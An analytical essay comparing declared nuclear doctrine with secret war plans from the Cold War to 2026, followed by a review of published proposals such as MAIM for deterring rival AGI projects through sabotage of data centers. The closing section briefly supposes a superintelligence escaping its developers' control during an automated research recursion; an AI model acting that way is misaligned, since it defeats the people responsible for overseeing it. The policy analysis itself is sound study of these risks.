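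Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) on July 25, 1980. It developed the limited options of 1974 and put more emphasis on what Soviet leaders valued. Brown told Hines he thought these leaders cared most about their own survival and power, then about preserving the Soviet state, then about keeping their empire, including Eastern Europe. PD-59 was meant to make clear that a global war would put all three at risk. Brown left cities off the target list partly because he was unsure how much Soviet leaders valued their population.

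Soviet leaders had to hear about the threat for it to deter them. Hines, drawing on interviews with Brown and Marshall, says that officials leaked the substance of the directive for this purpose. The leak was not well coordinated, since Secretary of State Edmund Muskie learned about the directive from the newspapers. Brown gave the official explanation at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, on August 20, two weeks after the first press reports.

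Soviet officers understood PD-59 as a policy of killing their leaders in a surprise first strike. Neither the directive nor Brown's Newport speech proposed such a strike. Brown denied that the policy was a first-strike strategy or assumed the United States could win a nuclear war, and he presented it as a refinement of existing policy. The declassified text concerns deterring aggression and denying an aggressor his aims if deterrence failed.

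But a suspicious reader could find support for his suspicions in the text, which listed military command and communications among the targets. It also called for planned attacks on the Soviet system of political control, and a president could carry these out promptly or hold them back for a long time. Brown told Hines that Soviet leaders were far down the target list, so that somebody would be left to negotiate with. The meaning of the threat depended on that order, but a Soviet officer could not check it, and a president could change it without telling anyone.

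New weapons made the worst interpretation more plausible. In the early 1980s the United States began putting Pershing II missiles in West Germany, where they could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Kataev argued that their only possible targets were the leaders in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. In 1980 the sentence "we can destroy what you value most" might have meant retaliation after a long war, but a few years later a Soviet reader could connect it with a missile that seemed suited to the first ten minutes of a war.

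Some American officials also intended more than Brown's explanation suggested. Brzezinski said that PD-59 was designed to give the United States the ability to fight a nuclear war. He believed that Soviet leaders accepted deterrence but took seriously the prospect of fighting a war if deterrence failed, and he wanted the United States to do the same. Soviet officers therefore misread who would strike first, but they were closer to the truth in believing that Washington was preparing to fight a nuclear war as well as deter one.

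Hines asked Korobushin whether PD-59 had influenced the General Staff. Korobushin said that it had, but that carrying it out would have been "futile". He then described the Dead Hand, a system for launching the surviving missiles after the country's leaders had died. In a crisis, the leaders would unlock it. If its sensors then detected the light, shock and radiation of a nuclear attack, specially protected rockets would take off and transmit launch orders to the missiles below.

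PD-59 cannot have inspired the Dead Hand. Kataev dated the first designs for the signal rockets to the mid-1960s and said they were in service by the late 1970s. The witnesses disagreed about whether the automatic trigger ever entered service. Danilevich said the government had stopped work on it as too dangerous, and Surikov said Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's own advice. Even so, Korobushin's answer shows a problem with threatening an enemy's leaders. Brown wanted the fear of death to make them more cautious. An officer could instead conclude that retaliation should no longer depend on their survival, which would have left nobody to negotiate the pause that American planners wanted.

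### Stolen war plans

Spies offered Moscow a way to compare American declarations with the actual war plans. William Kaufmann, who had drafted McNamara's no-cities message, later said that the Soviets had obtained the SIOP. The best-known theft that could support his statement was from an American military courier station for secret documents at Orly airport, near Paris. Robert Lee Johnson, an Army sergeant who guarded the station, took sealed envelopes from its vault on several nights between late 1962 and the spring of 1963. Soviet intelligence officers photographed the contents, and he returned the envelopes before morning.

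The Orly case does not prove that Moscow had the whole SIOP. According to published accounts, Johnson stole cipher materials and American and NATO plans for war in Europe, including information about nuclear weapons. The station served commands in Europe, which needed to know only their own part of the plan. The thefts also cannot explain why Khrushchev and Sokolovsky rejected McNamara's offer to spare cities, because Johnson began stealing documents months after they had rejected it.

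Surikov's testimony gives Kaufmann some independent support. Surikov told Hines that the Soviet view of American missiles came partly from direct intelligence about the SIOP. According to that intelligence, the Americans planned to attack Soviet strategic forces on strategic warning, before any Soviet missile had been launched. Surikov worked in the missile industry, not in espionage, so he was probably repeating what others had told him. But the information was substantially correct, since SIOP-63 did include options of this kind.

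An agent who stole only part of the SIOP, the American nuclear war plan, could have done more harm than one who stole all of it. Extracts describing a pre-emptive option would have confirmed the fear of a first strike, and Soviet readers might not have seen the other options or the conditions attached. They would also have trusted the extracts more than any speech, because the Americans had never meant them to be seen. If Moscow had such documents while McNamara was explaining assured destruction, his speeches would have looked like an attempt to conceal the real plan. Burr and Savranskaya think even full knowledge of the SIOP might have left Soviet generals just as worried, because every version had a pre-emptive option.

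### The Soviet pledge of 1982

American officials also had difficulty interpreting Soviet declarations. On June 15, 1982, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko read the United Nations General Assembly a message from Brezhnev promising that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. Western governments could easily treat this as propaganda. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with Eastern Europe, had larger conventional forces than NATO, so Moscow lost little by making the promise and would have gained a great deal if NATO had made the same one.

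The interviews suggest that the promise was nevertheless close to what the General Staff wanted. In the early 1970s its analysts had simulated a nuclear war in Europe and found that using even 2 percent of the available weapons would halt all operations for about two days. By 1981 the General Staff considered nuclear use in Europe counterproductive. Under Danilevich's directive, Soviet armies would instead mount a conventional offensive as far as the Rhine, while a new mobile missile, the SS-20, would discourage NATO from using its nuclear weapons. The army had reportedly been under instructions since 1975 not to use nuclear weapons first.

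For years, Soviet publications had given the opposite impression from Brezhnev's pledge. In 1966 the army issued two textbooks called *Tactics*, edited by the same general. The secret version was entirely about conventional war under the threat of nuclear attack, and the public one was mostly about nuclear war. Hines found that the army did not openly publish the secret version's preference for conventional war until 1982. The Soviet Union had its own declaratory-employment gap, since its public doctrine emphasized nuclear war more than its secret doctrine did. An American who had believed the public textbook would have had good reason to doubt the pledge.

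After German reunification, researchers could examine the East German army's records of Warsaw Pact exercises. A 1992 report by the German Defense Ministry found that nuclear weapons were an integral part of training, and that in many exercises of the late 1970s and early 1980s the Pact used them either in a surprise first strike or in a counterstrike. The historian Beatrice Heuser interpreted the same records differently. In her reading, the exercises always assumed that NATO was preparing to use nuclear weapons, and the Pact then struck before NATO could launch. General Makhmut Gareev, who had run Soviet training, said he was forbidden to practice starting a nuclear war.

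Hines sides with Heuser, and the distinction matters for judging Soviet intentions, though it does less to defend the pledge. Exercises are also not proof of what the Politburo would have ordered, but Batenin described a similar procedure for a real war. Soviet forces would first attack NATO's nuclear weapons with conventional ones. If they detected that NATO was about to launch, they would use nuclear weapons at once. He was confident that they would recognize an imminent launch, because Soviet intelligence could observe crews fitting warheads to missiles and listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's system for sending nuclear orders.

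Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had renounced pre-emption by 1980, but the renunciation may have covered only strikes between the superpowers' homelands. If Batenin was right about Europe, the Soviet Union could have been the first to use nuclear weapons in a war without anyone in Moscow believing it had broken its word. American planners had made much the same exception in the SIOP. Under the procedure Batenin described, NATO crews who fitted warheads only as a precaution could have triggered the strike that Brezhnev had promised not to make.

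## Why statements and war plans diverged, and when the difference mattered

The Soviet Union and the United States both published doctrine that described their war plans inaccurately. Deliberate deception explains part of this, but much of the gap came from the ordinary workings of large governments. Rosenberg and the Australian strategist Desmond Ball did much to uncover the gap on the American side. *The Origins of Overkill* (Rosenberg 1983) traces war planning from 1945 to 1960, and Ball's work covers the following decades. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg 1985) reprints long extracts from both.

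### Five causes of the gap

A speech takes weeks to write, but a war plan can take years because several offices have to work on it in turn. The president issues general guidance, the secretary of defense turns it into a weapons employment policy, and the Joint Chiefs add detail. Planners in Omaha then match weapons to targets and estimate the chance that each weapon will survive an attack on its base, launch properly, get through the defenses and destroy its target. Even the quick revision of 1961 and 1962 took nine months from the new guidance until the plan took effect.

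Changing the weapons can take longer than changing the plan. The original Minuteman missile could store only one target, and crews could launch it only in squadrons of 50, so it would have been almost useless for the kind of war McNamara described at Ann Arbor. After he adopted controlled response in 1961, Ball writes, the Air Force had the missile redesigned to store eight targets and to launch singly, which added about $840 million to the cost of the program.

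The planners also had considerable freedom in carrying out their instructions. The policy for the first SIOP set a minimum 75 percent chance of delivering a weapon to each target. According to Rosenberg, the planners aimed for 97 percent on the first 200 aiming points and 93 percent on the next 400. Suppose each weapon has a 60 percent chance of arriving, independently of the others. Two weapons would meet the 75 percent standard, because the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent. Reaching 97 percent would take four. The planners could therefore double the number of weapons assigned to a target without any change in policy.

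Leitenberg quotes a Pentagon official in the Reagan administration who said in 1984 that the military controlled targeting and had "never paid much attention to strategic concepts". That is too strong, since SIOP-63 did give presidents new choices. Presidents had also consented to much of what the planners did. Njolstad describes how Army and Navy strategists asked for a more flexible plan from 1957, and how Strategic Air Command resisted, partly to protect its position against the Navy's new Polaris submarines. Eisenhower could have overruled Strategic Air Command, but he insisted on using the whole stockpile in one "simultaneous" blow.

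Officials also wanted one doctrine to hold down budgets, reassure allies and deter Moscow. Ball thinks McNamara used doctrine largely as a weapon in his budget fights with the services. But assured destruction limited the size of the arsenal less than it appeared to. Leitenberg reports that until the mid-1970s, the land-based missiles, the submarines and the bombers each had to be able to carry out assured destruction alone, a requirement officials never explained publicly. If all three survived an attack, the country would have about three times the force needed for assured destruction. The NSSM 169 working group found that planners aimed the surplus at military targets. A standard defined by damage to cities and industry had therefore helped justify a large counterforce arsenal.

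Once officials had settled on public language that caused little trouble, they had reason to keep it. In 1974 a former assistant secretary of defense under McNamara admitted that he and other officials had "learned to talk in public only about deterrence and city attacks". Talk of fighting a nuclear war drew criticism, as did talk of sparing cities, which critics said weakened deterrence.

Because the war plan was secret, some of the people who discussed policy did not know what was in it. The physicist Richard Garwin, who served on a White House advisory panel on targeting in 1968, said he found no evidence that the White House or the National Security Council had known that the Pentagon was still aiming mainly at military targets. Leitenberg finds this hard to understand, given how much officials had told Congress. It is at least plausible that Johnson's staff did not know, since they had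 little reason to study target lists during the Vietnam War. But McNamara must have known, because his own aides had helped to write the guidance.

Finally, differently worded policies could describe much the same attack because military targets were near cities. In the September 1961 briefing for Kennedy, published in *SIOP-62* (Sagan 1987), the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that about 800 of the plan's roughly 1,000 aiming points were military. They doubted that Soviet leaders could tell an attack on military targets alone from a total attack, even if Washington announced the difference. They added that sparing cities had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure". The chiefs had a motive to say this because they did not want to break up the plan, but the Pentagon's 1962 casualty estimates partly support their claim.

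Even the word "priority" could mislead. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official under McNamara, explained that between 1960 and 1974 planners assigned weapons to urban and industrial targets first, to ensure that the United States could still destroy them after a surprise attack. But commanders in a war would probably have fired at missiles and airfields first, because those targets were more urgent. Officials could therefore truthfully describe either cities or Soviet missiles as the first priority.

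Delay accounts for much of the gap between statements and war plans after Schlesinger's announcement in 1974, because the old plan stayed in force for nearly two more years. Delay explains little of the gap under assured destruction, because the war plan was already in force when McNamara changed his public language. The budget was the main reason for the gap in his case.

### Four views of whether the gap matters

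The 1973 working group, whose report was published by the Office of the Historian, thought a government should threaten what it actually plans to do. The group described how the gap between threats and plans had affected the government's own work. The people who bought weapons had concentrated on deterring an all-out war and the people who aimed them on winning one, so neither had given enough attention to crises and limited attacks. The group claimed only that the new threat would deter at least as well as the old one. Its best argument was that if deterrence failed, a president would not have to choose between carrying out a threat that no longer served the country and abandoning it.

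An adversary cannot check whether a public threat matches a secret war plan. A statement that does match can also alarm the adversary, as Presidential Directive 59 alarmed Soviet officers. Matching statements to plans probably improves a government's own preparations more than it changes what the adversary believes.

According to another view, declaratory statements change little because adversaries judge a state by its forces. The Soviet officers' testimony supports this view. A military staff has good reason to focus on forces, because a government can change its intentions much faster than it can build missiles.

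But an enemy cannot tell from a country's forces alone how it will use them. In 1967 Deputy Secretary of Defense Cyrus Vance gave Congress estimates of Soviet deaths in a war that the United States began by attacking only military targets. He said the figures would change "very substantially" if the same forces attacked cities as well. Leitenberg quotes a Soviet writer who wrote that the balance of forces depends above all on "the plan of operation". Statements can also draw an enemy's attention to a use of existing weapons that it has neglected. Schlesinger's statements led the Soviet General Staff to study limited strikes before the United States had built any new weapons for them.

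Some officials prefer statements too vague to compare with a war plan. In March 1962 Kennedy said that Khrushchev must not be certain the United States would never strike first if its vital interests were threatened. Such vagueness makes an attacker somewhat less confident without obliging the president to act, so it also avoids most of the commitment trap. More recently, a congressional commission on America's strategic posture endorsed "calculated ambiguity in declaratory policy", according to the Congressional Research Service.

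Vagueness also causes problems. Allies want to know when the United States would fight for them, and an adversary who expects the worst will interpret a vague statement that way. Leaders who avoid hard choices in public may also avoid them when they instruct their planners. Leitenberg argues that civilian guidance was always vague enough for the planners to give priority to targeting Soviet weapons and limiting damage to the United States, which would mean that ambiguity gave the officers in Omaha more freedom than it gave the president.

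The last view is that a misleading declaration mostly misleads people at home. Leitenberg blames the confusion over assured destruction for more than twenty years of bad analysis, including hundreds of articles by people who did not understand how the United States planned to use its weapons. Advocates of more counterforce weapons repeated the mistake because it gave them a doctrine to attack, and supporters of arms control repeated it too. As a result, the public hardly debated the large part of the arsenal that the government had bought to limit damage. Ball and Richelson, in *Strategic Nuclear Targeting*, also set out to correct most Americans' ignorance of the actual war plans.

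A good objection to calling this deception is that an attentive senator could have learned the main facts. In 1968 a Senate questioner asked General Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether the war plans assigned weapons to limiting damage, and he answered, "They certainly do." Alain Enthoven told the same inquiry that the plan had kept separate options for attacking Soviet forces and cities since 1961–62, and in 1974 he had to explain again that assured destruction had never been a targeting doctrine. But censors deleted parts of Wheeler's answers from the published record, and hearing testimony reached far fewer people than McNamara's speeches.

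The disagreement between these views is partly about values, since a president might want statements and war plans to match for the sake of honesty, even if Moscow never noticed. But some of it is about facts, which evidence could help settle.

| View | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Threats and plans should match | An adversary becomes more cautious or less alarmed when a government brings its words closer to its plan without changing its forces |
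| Adversaries judge forces | Their private assessments change after deployments and alerts, but hardly at all after speeches |
| Vagueness works best | Vague threats restrain adversaries about as well as explicit ones, and leaders regret them less often |
| The main damage is at home | Legislators understand the plan less accurately than enemy intelligence officers do at the same date |

The claim about damage at home is the easiest to test, because historians can compare hearings and intelligence files with a declassified plan. Claims about deterrence are much harder to test. As Gavin points out, nothing happens when deterrence succeeds, so nobody can observe the success directly. Governments also tend to make explicit threats when they are already worried, which would make the threats look less effective than they are.

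Judging by the Cold War evidence, the gap between statements and war plans probably had little effect on whether Moscow expected terrible losses in a general war, because every version of the plan would have caused them. The gap could have mattered a great deal in a crisis, when a Soviet leader had to decide whether to fire early. In the United States, it affected budgets every year.

### Russia's doctrine of November 2024

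On November 19, 2024, Vladimir Putin approved a revised statement of when Russia might use nuclear weapons. The 2020 version had allowed nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state. The new one required only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. It also treated an attack by a non-nuclear country backed by a nuclear one as a joint attack by both, which plainly described Ukraine and its Western suppliers.

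Russian officials had spent months preparing the audience. According to bne IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China*, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov signaled a change in September 2024. Putin outlined the main revisions later that month, while Ukraine was asking for permission to fire Western long-range missiles into Russia. He had warned that granting permission would mean NATO countries were at war with Russia.

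The Biden administration gave permission in November anyway. Ukraine fired American ATACMS missiles at a depot in Russia's Bryansk region on the day Putin approved the doctrine, and British Storm Shadow missiles the next day. On November 21 Russia hit the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik. The missile can carry nuclear warheads but carried none in this strike, and Moscow notified Washington shortly before the launch. American officials said they had seen no change in Russia's nuclear posture and had no reason to change their own.

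Washington made its decision before Putin approved the final document, so the document could not have deterred it. The episode is therefore weaker support than it looks for the view that adversaries judge forces rather than statements, although Washington was watching warheads and alert levels, and the new text did not outweigh them. The earlier warnings may have worked for a while. Western governments withheld permission for months, partly because they feared escalation, and they sent missiles in limited numbers.

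The doctrine's vague wording helped Putin avoid a commitment trap. He alone could decide whether a threat was "critical", and the document reserved a right to use nuclear weapons without promising to use them. A harder case came in June 2025, when Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged strategic bombers at several Russian air bases. The doctrine allows Russia to use nuclear weapons after an attack on facilities whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response, but Russia did not use them. Its government could reasonably say that the attack had not met this condition, because most of Russia's strategic warheads are on missiles, but Western officials could also reasonably conclude that the next warning would be safe to ignore.

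Russia's doctrine allows far more than Russian leaders have so far chosen to do, but this doesn't show how far the doctrine departs from Russia's employment plans, which are secret. Outsiders also have fewer reliable facts about the forces themselves, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, lapsed in February 2026 and its inspections had stopped years earlier.

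### American employment guidance since 2024

American law now requires some of the disclosure that Congress lacked in the 1960s. The executive branch must give Congress a summary of changes to the president's employment guidance 60 days in advance, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. The public has had to wait longer. The first Trump administration issued guidance in April 2019 but published a summary only after the November 2020 election. The Biden administration also waited until after the 2024 election to publish its report on that year's guidance. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this left the administration's officials little time to influence the resulting plans, or to reassure allies unsure whether the next president would keep the policy.

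Donald Trump's second administration has chosen a less public process. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a Senate committee on March 3, 2026, that he planned no formal review of nuclear policy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The next month, congressional hearings revealed that the Pentagon was carrying out a smaller review. Edelman, Creedon and colleagues (2026), some of whom had recommended such a review, call it a "close hold mini review" in *Trump’s Nuclear Review*. The public National Defense Strategy of January 2026 had said little about nuclear forces. CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* finds one hint in it, a reference to "escalation management" absent from earlier strategy documents.

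In August, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) quoted Colby describing a "relook at the employment guidance", which he said was meant to give the White House more options. NBC News reported that the Pentagon was considering a larger role for tactical weapons against Russia and China. These were internal plans that the administration had not adopted at that point. Another Pentagon official told reporters that the review was about "deterrence, first and foremost", and that more tactical launchers would make an adversary less likely to consider using nuclear weapons in a regional war.

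A Chinese analyst could compare that reassurance with what Colby wrote before taking office. In a 2022 report, he and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on China's defense industry as well as its troops. The report may be a better guide to the new options than an official summary, because Colby wrote it before he had to speak for a government. It could also mislead, since officials often have to accept less than they recommended as private analysts.

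The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that Colby also wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation, the requirement to be able to destroy much of an enemy's nuclear force. That would be a large change, because some form of the requirement has influenced American targeting since 1950. It would also be good news for a Chinese or Russian commander who worries about losing his missiles in a first strike. But he might never hear of it, or he might hear of it together with plans for more tactical weapons and believe only those plans.

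Liang and Flatoff (2026) expect that the government may never openly embrace nuclear warfighting, and that its report to Congress may describe the changes in muted terms. If they are right, the 60-day rule will keep legislators less informed than intended. Muted language would also lose the benefit of the reassuring half of the policy. If Washington means to threaten Chinese and Russian missiles less, it has reason to say so clearly, and to make the statement believable by buying fewer of the weapons best suited to destroying those missiles.

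### China's promise and China's missiles

China has promised since its first nuclear test, in October 1964, that it will not use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. It repeated the promise in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. For most of that time the pledge was fairly easy to believe, because China had few missiles able to reach the United States and normally stored its warheads separately from them, which is poorly suited to a surprise attack.

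China's nuclear forces have changed much more than its declared doctrine. The Pentagon estimated in 2020 that China had a little over 200 warheads. By mid-2024 its estimate was above 600, and it expected more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 outside researchers using commercial satellite images found that China was building some 300 new missile silos in its northern and western deserts.

The buildup does not prove that the pledge is false. Even if China intends only to retaliate, it needs enough missiles for some to survive a first strike and get past American defenses, and its planners may have decided that their old force was too small. Colby's 2022 proposal would have given them another reason to expand it. But a government that had secretly abandoned the pledge might build the same silos, just as the same American missiles could have served a first or a second strike in 1962.

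American officials seem to be planning mainly around force numbers. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reports that Robert Kadlec, an assistant secretary of defense, told a House subcommittee that the 2026 review would examine the "two-peer problem" of facing both China and Russia. He called it the first opportunity to evaluate the threat in a "real and tangible" way. This is what we would expect if adversaries judge each other by their forces. It also results partly from China's secrecy. China publishes neither the size of its arsenal nor its targeting plans, so its pledge is almost the only thing it gives foreign analysts to weigh against satellite pictures.

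The Chinese government could make its no-first-use promise more informative by keeping warheads away from its new missile silos and letting outsiders confirm it. Doing so would put a government planning a first strike at a disadvantage, but also one that feared being struck first, because missiles without warheads cannot be launched before an attack reaches them.

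## Published proposals for deterring a rival's AGI project

Several AI researchers and strategists have proposed deterring rival governments from building the most advanced AI, and they take much of their vocabulary from nuclear doctrine. Their proposals cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* for an international halt to frontier AI development. He wrote that the countries that signed on should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes this passage.

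The most widely discussed proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), describes a condition it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name modeled on mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. None of them spoke for a government when they released the paper in March 2025, so it isn't declaratory policy. But it has the form of a doctrine, because it describes who would attack what, under what circumstances, and why this should make everyone more careful.

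### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the fear that a country with sole control of a superintelligence might invent weapons far faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. The proposal compares this advantage to the conquistadors' over the Aztecs. A country that built a superintelligence and lost control of it would also endanger everyone, so rivals would have reason to fear the project whether it succeeded or failed. Promises would not help much. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observe that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

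The main danger described in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. The paper argues that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close, so it treats an attempt to start one as a bid for dominance.

Rivals could interfere with an AGI project before it finished. Frontier AI needs data centers that cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most AI companies also have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. A threatened government could begin with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally wider hostilities.

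According to the proposal, a government that expects a rival to disable its AGI project before completion has less reason to attempt one. If the rival expects the same, both hold back without having to trust each other.

### An existing condition or a recommendation?

Hendrycks and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this restraint exists yet. In the abstract, MAIM "already describes" the situation of the leading AI powers. In the summary, those powers are "already approaching" it, and in the answers to common questions it "may soon exist". In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article for general readers, they wrote that "we may soon enter" such a condition.

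The paper calls MAIM the default regime but also gives advice on maintaining it. It recommends that governments tell each other how they would escalate, so that a small act of sabotage does not look like the start of a war. It also recommends that they develop the means of sabotage, monitor each other's projects, build data centers away from cities, and work toward inspections. This advice can be good even if the regime does not exist yet. The claim that it already exists is harder to support, because MAIM requires governments to believe each other's threats. Whether any government has prepared to carry out such a threat is a separate question.

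Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that they could not tell whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. A defender replying below their article conceded that the MAIM paper "could have been clearer". As he read it, the paper predicts that states can cripple each other's AI projects and have good reason to do so, and recommends that they keep those projects vulnerable even if technical progress makes them easier to hide or protect. This recommendation applies McNamara's case against missile defense to data centers, but Soviet officers never accepted that their own country's vulnerability was desirable.

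The claim in March 2025 was that deterrence was already the default. By September, Hendrycks and Khoja were writing of converting "the default regime of unstructured preemption into a more stable deterrence dynamic". In this later version, frightened governments attack without warning by default, and they still have to build deterrence.

### Washington and Beijing as readers

Hendrycks and colleagues spend much of their paper telling Washington what Beijing would do, whereas McNamara and Schlesinger told Moscow what Washington would do. The clearest example is their argument against a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, a crash program led by the American government. They argue that supporters of such a program assume rivals would accept permanent inferiority or a risk of extinction instead of acting to prevent either. In the TIME article they predict that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin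 would respond with threats of sabotage "if we approach recursively-improving superintelligence", where "we" means Americans.

The chapter on competitiveness also addresses Washington, since it recommends making more advanced chips in the United States and easing the immigration of AI scientists. The Center for AI Safety promotes the paper with a call for policymakers to act on it "to ensure U.S. leadership". Hendrycks presented it to yet another audience in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about losing control of AI. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

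No chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* addresses Beijing alone. Its advice on stability depends most on Chinese readers, because an escalation ladder is useful only if both governments recognize its rungs. A Chinese official who read it would learn that three prominent Americans consider a Chinese attack on an American superintelligence project a rational response and expect Washington to treat a Chinese project the same way, but not what the American government had decided. He might also conclude from the chapter on competitiveness that the three wanted China to hold back while the United States kept its lead. Schlesinger created a similar problem in 1974 when he asked for research on silo-killing warheads in the same document that explained limited nuclear options.

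The paper gives Washington little evidence of Beijing's intentions, because it doesn't speak for Beijing. People who want a slower race would warn of Chinese sabotage whether or not Beijing intended any. The warning therefore has to persuade by its reasoning, which is why critics have concentrated on the details.

### What four critiques find missing

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), from the research organization RAND, was the first critique. It appeared on March 13, 2025, about a week after the paper. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published theirs on April 2, and David Abecassis followed with an essay for MIRI on April 11. In August, Jason Ross Arnold published *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks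 edits.

| Critique | What the declared threat lacks |
|---|---|
| Rehman and colleagues | An obvious threshold for attacking; a non-nuclear way to hit hundreds of targets; a penalty worse than giving up the project voluntarily |
| Wildeford and Delaney | A clear red line; reliable sight of a rival's progress; confidence that sabotage would work; an answer to threats of retaliation |
| MIRI | A red line that outsiders can monitor and a rival cannot slip past; sabotage that stops a project instead of delaying it |
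| AI Frontiers | Indicators of progress beyond chips, computing power and data centers; clear thresholds for action |

### Pre-emption under a retaliatory name

Some criticism of MAIM concerns the comparison its name invites with mutual assured destruction. Mutual assured destruction depends on retaliation, whereas a government carrying out a MAIM threat would act before its rival finished its project. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from early 2026, objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", because the Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference. They call the nuclear comparison "pedagogical" and think critics who ask whether retaliation would be reliable are applying the wrong test. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear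 program.

The comparison with Iran helps only a little, because China could answer an attack with nuclear weapons and Iran could not. Among Cold War policies, MAIM most resembles the pre-emptive options in SIOP-63, which McNamara left out of his speeches, rather than the assured destruction he talked about in public.

A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why a proposal for deterring a rival's AGI project would abandon retaliation. In the model's nuclear case, a first strike is worth attempting only if its value to the attacker exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of the attempt, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before he can use them. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with an even chance of success must be worth more than 102, and one with a one-in-ten chance must be worth more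 than 910. Each side can therefore wait in reasonable safety. In the AGI race, the model assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser cannot retaliate. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers the full damage too. Waiting offers almost no protection in this race, so any threat has to take effect before it ends.

### A red line that is hard to see

In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks proposed "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line. The paper was less definite, and listed defining escalation thresholds among the unsolved "wicked" problems. In September, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM "does specify useful redlines" and again named fully automated AI research, but wrote of "a huge fleet" of AIs instead of thousands.

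AI research could go about ten times faster without being "fully" automated if AI did nine-tenths of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. Wildeford and Delaney call this kind of gradual approach "salami slicing". MIRI adds that a model trained to write software will probably also be good at AI research, so a rival cannot easily forbid one and tolerate the other. Even developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after its main training.

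Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that the country might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons not to. The example also counts against MAIM, because if vague nuclear threats deter cyberattacks, they should also deter the cyberattacks on which MAIM relies. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar statement in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review as a reason for China not to attack American data centers.

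*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, offers a better example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably fly more aggressively if it knew that nobody would ever fire. However, a pilot near a border knows where he is, while a government watching a foreign AI project may not know how close the project is to superintelligence, and the developers may not know either.

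Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, thinks MAIM relies too heavily on tracking chips, computing power and data centers, because better algorithms can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A government could therefore miss a breakthrough, or mistake a stockpile of chips for a bid for dominance when the buyer was only planning a national cloud service. Spreading the work over many laboratories would make both errors more likely, as would disinformation. Spying would also raise tensions, since an agent who can monitor a project can usually steal from it. If each government feared that the other might attack by mistake, each would have a reason to attack first.

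Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers exist in any race for superintelligence, and that inspections and regular talks would reduce them. They are right that governments would be poorly informed with or without MAIM. But a government that has publicly threatened sabotage has more reason to act on doubtful evidence, because doing nothing would damage its credibility, a problem Sagan calls the commitment trap. Governments can also misread the evidence that inspections provide, just as Soviet officers drew the wrong conclusion from good photographs of American missile silos.

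Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with their critics about how quickly a recursion would produce superintelligence. They say that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time to respond. MIRI considers a much faster recursion plausible, and objects that a line drawn at recursion is as late as a line could be. Delaney notes that a slow recursion would create a different problem, because the leading country might never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking.

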